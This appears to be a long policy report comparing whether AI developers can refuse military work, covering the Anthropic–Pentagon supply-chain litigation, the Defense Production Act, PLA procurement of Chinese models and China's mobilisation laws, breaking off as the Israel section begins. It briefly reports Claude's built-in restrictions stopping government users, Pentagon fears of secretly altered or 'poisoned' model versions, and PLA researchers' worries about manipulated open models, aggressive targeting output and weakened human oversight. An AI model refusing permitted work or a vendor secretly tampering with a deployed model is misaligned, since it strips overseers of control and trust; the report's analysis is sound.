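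Anthropic could argue under the First Amendment that training a model in particular values is expression, which the government can't compel. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) helps this argument, because the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. The argument is much weaker against an order that changes only a licence, since that looks like ordinary regulation of commerce. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, which would make an order more expensive but wouldn't block it. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over private mills without authority from Congress, so an order that went beyond the act's text would be vulnerable even in wartime.

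Most of the act's powers are also temporary. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 ran only to 30 September 2025, and the powers have since depended on further extensions. An order issued in December 2026 would therefore bind a company only if the latest extension still applied, so a company that receives one should check that first. While the powers are in force, an official can issue an order without a judge's approval, and the company must comply or risk prosecution. A developer has a weaker case against compulsion for a model it already sells than for one it would have to build.

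### Two statutes for one label

The supply chain designations rested on different laws, and most of what looks contradictory in the two rulings starts there.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised technology industry exposed Pentagon systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives similar powers to agency heads across the government and defines the risk more broadly.

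| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Procedure | Written finding that less intrusive measures won't do; explanation of them to Congress | The same finding; notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
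| Reach | Sensitive Pentagon systems and the products bought for them | The agency's information technology, including subcontractors' work for it |
| Who reviews it | Federal district courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Neither law allows a general boycott. Under the 4713 designation, a defence contractor can't use Claude in its work for the Pentagon but can use it to run its own payroll.

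### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin considered Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the 3252 designation together, and gave Anthropic judgment on almost all of its claims.

To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government's lawyers argued that disputes over a contract aren't protected speech. Lin disagreed, because the proper limits on military AI concern the public even when they come up in a negotiation. She cited officials' own statements as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had attributed the growing risk partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

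The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. Its lawyers had said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. That inference is uncertain, since an agency may tolerate a risk from a supplier it gets on with. The breadth of the bans is better evidence, because a dispute over military contract terms doesn't explain why agencies with no military work had to drop Claude the same evening.

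Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter was urgent. She saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when any new version of Claude goes into service. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which had also required advance notice in the case of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

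A hearing might have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon's main fear rested on a technical mistake. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A week later Michael's second declaration dropped that claim and addressed only updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that the remaining complaint was about trust, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms.

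The procedure was also poor. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any.

Lin set the 3252 designation aside and barred the agencies that had acted on the bans from carrying them out. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

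### The September ruling for the Pentagon

That uncertainty was decisive in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the 4713 designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the statute covered.

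His grounds were that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of, that those restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and that the questions about the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin had looked at some of the same evidence, including the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and concluded little from it.

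The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant it, as CCIA explained. Under that reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant, and the majority did not need to find that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

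His answer to the point about installed copies is the majority's best argument. He wrote that the Pentagon can't rely for long on models "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each new version. He had raised the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing each version reduces this risk, but nobody can test a model on every request it will receive in a war. However, the same is true of every developer's models. OpenAI's power to update its safety software also looks like a way of controlling a product so that it declines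 some uses. The difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's term.

On procedure, the majority held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company also challenged that refusal as a precaution, and the court dealt with both petitions together. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic's objection had failed, the company could not show that an earlier one would have succeeded. But Hegseth, who considered the objection, had said publicly in February that his decision was final, which makes this reasoning less reassuring.

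The free speech ruling conflicts most directly with Lin's. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon did not punish it for that in 2024 or 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas also wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's seldom helps to judge whether an executive action is lawful.

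The timeline is good evidence, but it also fits Lin's account, because Amodei refused and made his most prominent public criticism in the same statement. Hegseth's threat of 24 February supports the majority more strongly, since he made it before that statement and tied it to the contract term. The judges also disagreed partly because their cases differed in scope. Lin was judging two sweeping public bans and a designation, while Katsas was judging a single exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute explains much more naturally.

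Katsas added that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. He concluded by leaving it to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks, in a passage quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. Congress had listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She read the legislative history as also being concerned with "nefarious actors". In her view, the word therefore did not cover a supplier that openly enforces the terms in its contract. Because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not reach the free speech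 question.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Henderson thought Anthropic fell within the definition, but her own words, as CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote them, show that she thought it did not.

Henderson also argued that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. On her account, the majority's logic treats a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable as a certain manipulator, not just a possible one.

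The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "an adversary", and presumably meant something by the change. This counts against Henderson, but it bears more on who can pose the risk than on what they have to do. A dictionary meaning of "manipulate" that covers any deliberate control also makes the other verbs in the list largely redundant. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

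If the ruling stands, the August judgment offers much less protection to the next company that refuses than it first appeared to. An official who wants to exclude that company can use section 4713, cite the term it rejected and say nothing about it on social media. The company could then challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, where its lack of bad intent would not help.

### What the refusal cost

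Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, but they are the plaintiff's own projections and assume that every ban would stay in force. Lin's injunction stopped most of the bans after four weeks.

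The documented losses from before the injunction are smaller. More than a hundred business customers and some investors contacted Anthropic with concerns about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the court that their members were re-engineering products and that contracts and partnerships had stopped, often because it was unclear whether Claude-assisted work counted as a violation.

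The government pointed to Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation in the months that followed, and argued that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had restored the earlier position. The growth is weak evidence of what the bans would have done, but it does show that a company with large civilian sales can survive the 4713 designation, which stayed in force. That designation alone could put a start-up out of business if it earned 60 percent of its income from defence contractors, and the start-up might not have the money to fight in two courts.

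Independent courts reviewed the penalties, which is what the sixth question asks for, but they moved at very different speeds. In California, Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued. In Washington, it waited more than six months for a decision while the designation remained in force, and then lost.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the government. The support did not reduce the harm to Anthropic, but it suggests that others in the industry saw the penalty as a threat to them too.

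### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's and with earlier precedent. Anthropic also argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

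Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the chances were better than usual here, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was apparently still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. If the judges deny it, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

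In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED expected years of further appeals over both rulings.

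## China: military-civil fusion and private AI companies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced a public record of emails, sworn declarations and two court rulings. Researchers studying the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have to rely mostly on statutes, procurement notices and company press statements. With less evidence available, people tend to make sweeping claims. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in San Francisco in January 2020 that Chinese companies must by law share technology with the military. If he was right, there is little point in asking the six questions about China, because developers there have no say in whether the military gets their technology.

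Many suppliers are willing to sell to the People's Liberation Army, which can also use many of the country's best models without asking permission. The state has wide powers to direct companies once it declares a mobilisation. It is much less certain whether a company could refuse an ordinary peacetime contract.

### How military-civil fusion works

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the arms industry with the civilian economy since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, explains how the emphasis later changed. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since used the policy to draw civilian technology into the PLA and to make state-owned arms makers face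 some competition.

In January 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to run the policy. Local governments do much of the practical work. Beijing has a military-civil fusion industrial park in its Zhongguancun technology district, and provincial governments invest in promising suppliers. One of these is the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, which a former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the company, and it later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

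Most suppliers have commercial motives for working with the PLA. According to McFaul and colleagues, military contracts can bring higher margins than civilian sales, where open competition keeps prices down. A company that does well on a public tender may be invited to bid for work that the PLA never advertises. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and gain some prestige. These benefits are much more attractive to a firm with forty employees than to Alibaba or Baidu, which have large civilian revenues and American investors to worry about.

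Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai criticised common American claims about fusion in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found an unfinished policy that relied heavily on incentives and met resistance from entrenched interests, and they objected to officials describing it as a finished system that conscripts every Chinese company. McFaul and colleagues, writing four years later with much better data, saw more progress but still reported that newcomers face high barriers and that the state shields its own arms makers from competition for major weapons. Many private firms have struggled to get into military work, which fits badly with the idea that they are unable to stay out of it.

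The phrase "military-civil fusion" has become rarer in official Chinese texts. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear and think that the goals have stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that the label now does commercial harm to firms that Beijing wants to help, because since 2021 the Pentagon has been able to list a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor". When Chinese legislators revised the National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, they wrote into its opening principles that the country should lodge military strength in the civilian sector and strengthen its "integrated national strategic system", which is the Xi government's term for the aim of fusion. Fewer mentions of "military-civil fusion" may therefore not mean that the policy is fading.

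### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched by keyword, used language models to sort the notices and extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. The notices listed 3,789 organisations as bidders, and 1,560 of them won at least one contract.

The researchers classed 243 (72 percent) of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts as nontraditional vendors, which for this study meant companies that don't report state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

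Among repeat winners, state-owned enterprises won contracts with a stated value of $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million, so private companies received about a quarter of the total. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned enterprise and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and another for a decision-support system. It grew out of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has also worked on state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

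The often repeated figure of "three-quarters" is a share of repeat winners. It excludes the 1,222 organisations that won only once, which the researchers did not classify, and it is far from the private share of spending.

The data has some large gaps. The notices exclude classified contracts, which presumably include much of the most sensitive work. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years, while outside estimates put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. A batch of notices from early 2023 is missing. Because Chinese ownership structures are hard to trace, the researchers also expect that many of the companies they classed as nontraditional have informal or hidden ties to the state.

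The notices have a more basic limitation as evidence of whether companies can refuse military work, because they record only who bid and who won. They omit companies that saw a tender and decided not to bid, as well as those that turned down a private approach from an officer. The data can therefore show willingness but not reluctance or compulsion. Even so, thousands of organisations competed for contracts that were mostly small. They included civilian universities with no prominent military links, such as East China Normal University, which won five. The PLA can easily find another supplier for ordinary AI work, so officials have little reason to force anyone.

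### Why the PLA doesn't need DeepSeek's permission

The PLA has fewer suppliers of leading language models to choose from, but it often doesn't need one. DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, identifies dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that specified tools built on DeepSeek.

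The exact number of PLA procurement notices naming DeepSeek is uncertain, but they were a tiny fraction of those on the PLA's procurement site, which posts around 25,000 a day. Reuters reviewed the notices independently and found about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News, but could not verify all the notices Jamestown had seen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Both counts show demand from PLA units, but neither measures how much the PLA uses the models in practice.

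Private firms won most of these contracts, and DeepSeek need not have been a party to any of them. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company that builds servers around Huawei's chips and has clearance for classified projects. A firm like this can download a DeepSeek model, adapt it to the army's hardware and documents, and install it on a closed military network without telling DeepSeek. The army therefore doesn't need DeepSeek's consent (question 1), and DeepSeek can't stop the service (question 4).

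DeepSeek's earlier model licence forbade all military use (question 3), and the company first released its V3 model under that licence in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, its reasoning model, under the MIT licence, which allows any use, and in March it moved V3 to the same terms. The change may have had nothing to do with the PLA, since software developers generally prefer the MIT licence. The old clause would have been very hard to enforce anyway, because DeepSeek would have had to learn of a breach and then sue a defence contractor in a Chinese court.

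DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Its silence is weak evidence of its position, because not responding would be sensible whether the company objected or approved.

Because the developer is not involved, the army and its contractors have to judge safety themselves. The Chinese military researchers Cheung and Lau cite praise the models for running well on domestic chips and using less computing power than Western rivals, but they also raise doubts. Experts at a PLA artillery academy warned that R1 is too large for small drones, and that the more compact V3 sometimes produces unstable or risky tactical output, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others worried that attackers could study an open model's code and manipulate it, or that automated reasoning would weaken human oversight of lethal decisions. Amodei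 raised similar objections about reliability to the Pentagon. In China, the objections come from the PLA's own researchers, who can recommend caution but have no contract that would let them insist on it.

The PLA also wants technology from companies other than DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests to deploy models trained by Alibaba and iFlytek, and requests for DJI drones and Unitree's robotic dogs. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, so a PLA unit can use those without the company's help, and a request for one doesn't prove that Alibaba helped. The PLA can use foreign developers' published models in the same way, and Chinese military researchers have adapted Meta's Llama.

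A developer that keeps a model closed has something to withhold. Alibaba, for instance, has not published some of its largest models. To use one of these, the PLA would have to persuade the company or find a law that compels it.

### What the law can require

Four statutes matter most for question 5. Most discussion of them centres on the first.

| Law and current version | Main duties | When they apply |
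| --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017, amended 27 April 2018 | Article 7: organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14: intelligence agencies may require that help | At any time, for intelligence work |
| National Security Law, 2015 | Article 77: organisations and citizens must give security, police and relevant military bodies "necessary support and assistance" | At any time, for state security |
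| National Defense Law, revised 26 December 2020 | Article 56: organisations and citizens must support defence and assist the armed forces. Article 51: the state may requisition property | Article 56 at any time; Article 51 for mobilisation |
| National Defense Mobilization Law, revised 28 August 2026, in force 1 October 2026 | Article 10: complete preparations in peacetime and assigned tasks after mobilisation. Article 26: supply data for surveys. Article 49: give military production priority | Preparations and surveys at any time; tasks and priority after mobilisation |

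Article 5 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in the National People's Congress' English text, includes military intelligence agencies among the bodies that may use the law's powers. A PLA intelligence officer could therefore rely on Article 14 to ask a company for help. The current version keeps that power, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work may face a warning, up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Among the law's protections, Article 8 requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, Article 25 provides compensation for losses, and Article 27 lets a company report an agency that exceeds its powers. But the company would have to make that report to the authorities themselves, and the article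 does not mention an independent court.

Article 56 of the defence law is broader because it covers help with training, combat readiness and military operations, and vaguer because it sets no price, procedure or penalty. Article 54 is more concrete, but it applies only to companies that have taken on defence work or accepted a military purchase. These companies must deliver goods and services of the required quality. The article doesn't oblige anyone to accept a purchase.

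The newly revised Mobilization Law is the strongest of the four. The text published by the Chinese legal news site 法治网 (*中华人民共和国国防动员法*, 2026) has several provisions that could affect an AI developer before any war. Officials survey the country's mobilisation potential, and a new duty in Article 26 requires those surveyed to provide truthful, complete and timely data. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview with two Chinese scholars in the military press, presents this duty as part of an effort to establish what resources the state could draw on. If officials decided to survey computing capacity or trained models, a developer could not lawfully decline to report its own.

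Articles 28 and 29 could give the military more influence over a company's products. The government keeps a catalogue of products closely related to national defence. Their makers must design them to meet defence requirements, and the military is consulted before a design becomes final. A Chinese developer should first check whether the catalogue includes any AI system, because the developer of a listed system would have to meet the military's requirements even without a contract.

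Legislators strengthened the technology provisions of the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law while reviewing the bill. The April draft, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), had a single line on setting up a data service for mobilisation. The final Article 7 adds that the state will collect and use closely related data in accordance with the law. A new Article 8 commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilisation and building up forces in emerging fields. The Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* interprets the draft's technology provisions as an attempt to make civilian infrastructure a dependable base for military operations.

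Once the state declares a mobilisation, firms with military production tasks must carry them out, and under Article 49 anyone supplying them with technology, data or software must put those needs first. This resembles a priority order under the US Defense Production Act. The state compensates companies that take on these tasks for direct losses. If stockpiles run short, governments may also requisition civilian property. At a public lecture in Nanjing on 27 November, attended by local company managers, officials gave vehicles, sites and equipment as examples, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026). They said the state must return what it borrows, pay fair compensation for damage and leave household necessities alone.

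The 2010 version of China's defence mobilisation law defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials, a list that covers servers more easily than model parameters. The Polish research institute OSW, however, judged that the revision greatly expands the state's ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly, without revolutionising the system as a whole (OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026)). If a company refused military orders after mobilisation, the 2010 version also allowed governments to force it to fulfil them and to fine it. The revised law retains a chapter on liability, so these penalties may still apply.

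The state can use these powers without being at war. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, may order a general or partial mobilisation when something threatens the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests". Under Article 14, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, can immediately take necessary measures against a direct threat while reporting to the legislature. OSW argues that in practice the revision leaves the decision with the Party and Xi personally.

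It is unclear how well the system would work. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's mobilisation bureaucracy had long suffered from confusing lines of authority, poor staffing and unreliable data on national resources. The new survey duty looks like a response to the unreliable data. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) emphasises clearer roles for military and civilian authorities, which suggests that Beijing also recognised the confusion over authority.

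### Is there a general duty to obey?

Most of the argument about these laws has concerned Article 7 of the intelligence law. Shortly after the law passed, Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, warned of "ill-defined and open-ended new security obligations". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a contributed paper published by the Government of Canada, likewise concluded that citizens have a duty to cooperate, but noted that the law partly codified existing practice. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned more cautiously that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to help with intelligence work.

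Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who runs the translation site China Law Translate, challenged the strong reading in 2019. He pointed out that companies must help "in accordance with law", so what Article 7 requires depends on other rules, and it does not by itself oblige them to do whatever an agent asks. Much of the work the statute describes is also defensive, such as collecting information on foreign-backed threats to China. But Daum thought the wording mattered less than people supposed, because the Party can pressure companies whether or not a statute gives it the power.

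Daum seems right about the text, but his correction doesn't resolve Tanner's worry. How far "law" and "necessity" limit the duty depends on who interprets those words, and in China the agency asking for help will usually be the first to interpret them. Neither reading supports Pompeo's version, because Article 7 concerns intelligence work, not sharing technology with the armed forces in general.

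Suppose that, in peacetime and without mobilisation, a PLA weapons institute wants a private lab in Shanghai to adapt an unreleased model to rank targets. The intelligence law fits poorly because the institute isn't an intelligence agency, though the law would cover a request from military intelligence to analyse satellite images. The National Security Law's duty to give "necessary support" to relevant military bodies, which China Justice Observer lists among citizens' obligations, is closer, but applying it would require arguing that ranking targets is state security work and that this particular lab's help is necessary. Article 56 of the defence law fits best but is the least specific. The Mobilization Law's priority rules aren't in force, and the lab has no existing military task.

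In practice the institute would publish a tender or telephone the lab. If the lab refused, the institute would have trouble citing an article of law that the lab had clearly broken, and the lab would have trouble citing one that protected it. On paper, an American official acting under the Defense Production Act has a more definite peacetime power than the institute, with a procedure and a stated criminal penalty. The important difference between the two countries is what happens after a lab refuses.

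### What the companies say

Chinese companies have talked about military work mostly when the American government accused them of doing it. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of Chinese companies it believes are helping the PLA, known as the "1260H list". On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, months after posting a similar version and withdrawing it within minutes (The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026)). The new version also included the robot maker Unitree. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The list now has more than 100 names.

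Listing is not itself a sanction. From the end of June 2026 the Pentagon could no longer contract directly with listed companies, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through third parties either. The greater harm is to a company's reputation, because investors treat the list as a sign that harsher restrictions may follow.

Alibaba and Baidu denied the charge the next day. Alibaba stated that it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and threatened legal action. A Baidu spokesperson called the suggestion "entirely baseless". Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, reported both statements in *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Its decision to publish these denials from two of China's largest companies suggests that Beijing does not expect every company to be proud of serving the PLA.

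The denials are weak evidence of the companies' conduct. Both companies have shares traded in New York and a strong financial reason to deny military ties, and neither statement contains a promise to turn the PLA away in future. The denials may still be accurate, because the American definition of a military company is very wide. A company can count as a fusion contributor by doing research projects with China's industry ministry or being based in a fusion industrial zone, without ever selling the PLA a model. Alibaba can also truthfully deny being a military company while PLA units run models it has published for anyone to use.

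In April 2022, DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, went further than a denial and suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine so that nobody would use its drones in combat. Both sides had already used its products in the war. DJI also said its distributors had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use. It lost sales by refusing, though the customers were foreign. Its general policy against military use also applies, on its face, to the PLA, but the PLA still seeks DJI drones in its procurement notices. A PLA unit can buy a drone from a reseller much as it can download a model, so the notices don't establish whether DJI agreed to any sale.

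In September 2025 a US federal judge, Paul Friedman, upheld DJI's place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. He treated DJI's ban on military use as irrelevant because its drones had substantial military applications whatever the company intended. DJI appealed. The ruling weakens the commercial case for Chinese developers to refuse to work with the PLA, because a company that refuses may be listed anyway.

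In October 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies signed an open letter pledging not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". The pledge leaves room for much military work, since a robot dog that carries supplies or scouts a building isn't a weapon. PLA units have also asked for Unitree's robot dogs, but as with DJI, these requests don't show what the company agreed to.

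None of these statements mentions the company turning down the PLA as a customer. A private refusal could easily have left no public record, since the company would not want to advertise it at home and the PLA would have no reason to publish it. Chinese journalists also have nothing like the lawsuit that revealed OpenAI's disputed clause.

### What refusing might cost

Losing a contract would cost most nontraditional vendors a modest amount, $170,000 on average. The penalties the PLA publishes are for misconduct in bidding and delivery, so they apply to companies that chose to sell to it. 100 Trust, which has one of the largest DeepSeek contracts, was penalized for a procurement violation of a kind common among PLA suppliers.

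The state could also punish a company outside the contract. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, criticised regulators in a speech. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Neither case involved the PLA, and the competition case against Alibaba had some substance. But executives at every large Chinese technology company saw what happened, and they know that the state licenses their products, inspects their data handling and can open an investigation at any time. An official seeking a reluctant lab's cooperation would therefore probably not need to mention these powers.

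A Chinese company punished for refusing a military request would have little prospect of an independent review. Chinese companies can and do sue government bodies, but Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs from the courts' jurisdiction. A company could argue that quiet retaliation by a market regulator is not such an act, but it would have even more difficulty proving that the retaliation was connected to a military request. Anthropic persuaded Judge Lin partly because American officials had explained their motives on social media, which a Chinese regulator is unlikely to do.

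The record shows that thousands of Chinese organisations compete to sell AI to the PLA, that private companies win many contracts, most of them small, and that published models reach military networks without their developers' involvement. The claim that no company may refuse to work with the PLA is an inference from vague statutes, the state's power over business and the shortage of public refusals. The statutes and the state's power give companies good reason to fear refusing. The shortage of public refusals is poor evidence, because it could also mean that most companies are willing to sell or that refusals stay private.

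The claim that Chinese AI companies cannot refuse military work is more convincing for some companies than for others. A small drone software firm that ignores a tender probably risks nothing, because others will bid and nobody will notice. A lab with the country's best closed model may well be unable to refuse, even if no statute forbids refusal, since the PLA would have no good substitute and senior officials might take an interest. Refusing would immediately become harder if the state ordered a mobilisation.

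In China, a lab's decision to publish a model affects military access more than its later decision to accept or reject a contract. While the model is closed, the PLA has to request access, and somebody has to take responsibility for pressing the request. Once the model is published, the PLA can use it without asking. Many of China's leading labs have published models for commercial reasons, to win users abroad and attract engineers. In doing so, they have given up most of their control over military use without any official having to ask them to.

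## Israel: reserve service, start-ups and foreign cloud providers

A Chinese lab loses control over military use of its model when it publishes it. An Israeli company can keep its model closed, but its engineers may still build something similar for the army, because many of them are also reserve soldiers. The Israeli state has no such hold over Google, Amazon or Microsoft, so it has depended on contract terms for access to the cloud services its army has come to rely on. Israeli start-ups and foreign cloud providers therefore differ greatly in how far they can refuse military use.

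### How the army reaches Israeli engineers

Most Jewish Israelis must enlist at 18, though many ultra-Orthodox men have long avoided service. The army tests teenagers for technical ability before they enlist and sends some of the strongest to units such as Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyses communications, roughly as the NSA does in the United States. A 20-year-old there may work with data that no civilian employer would give someone that age.

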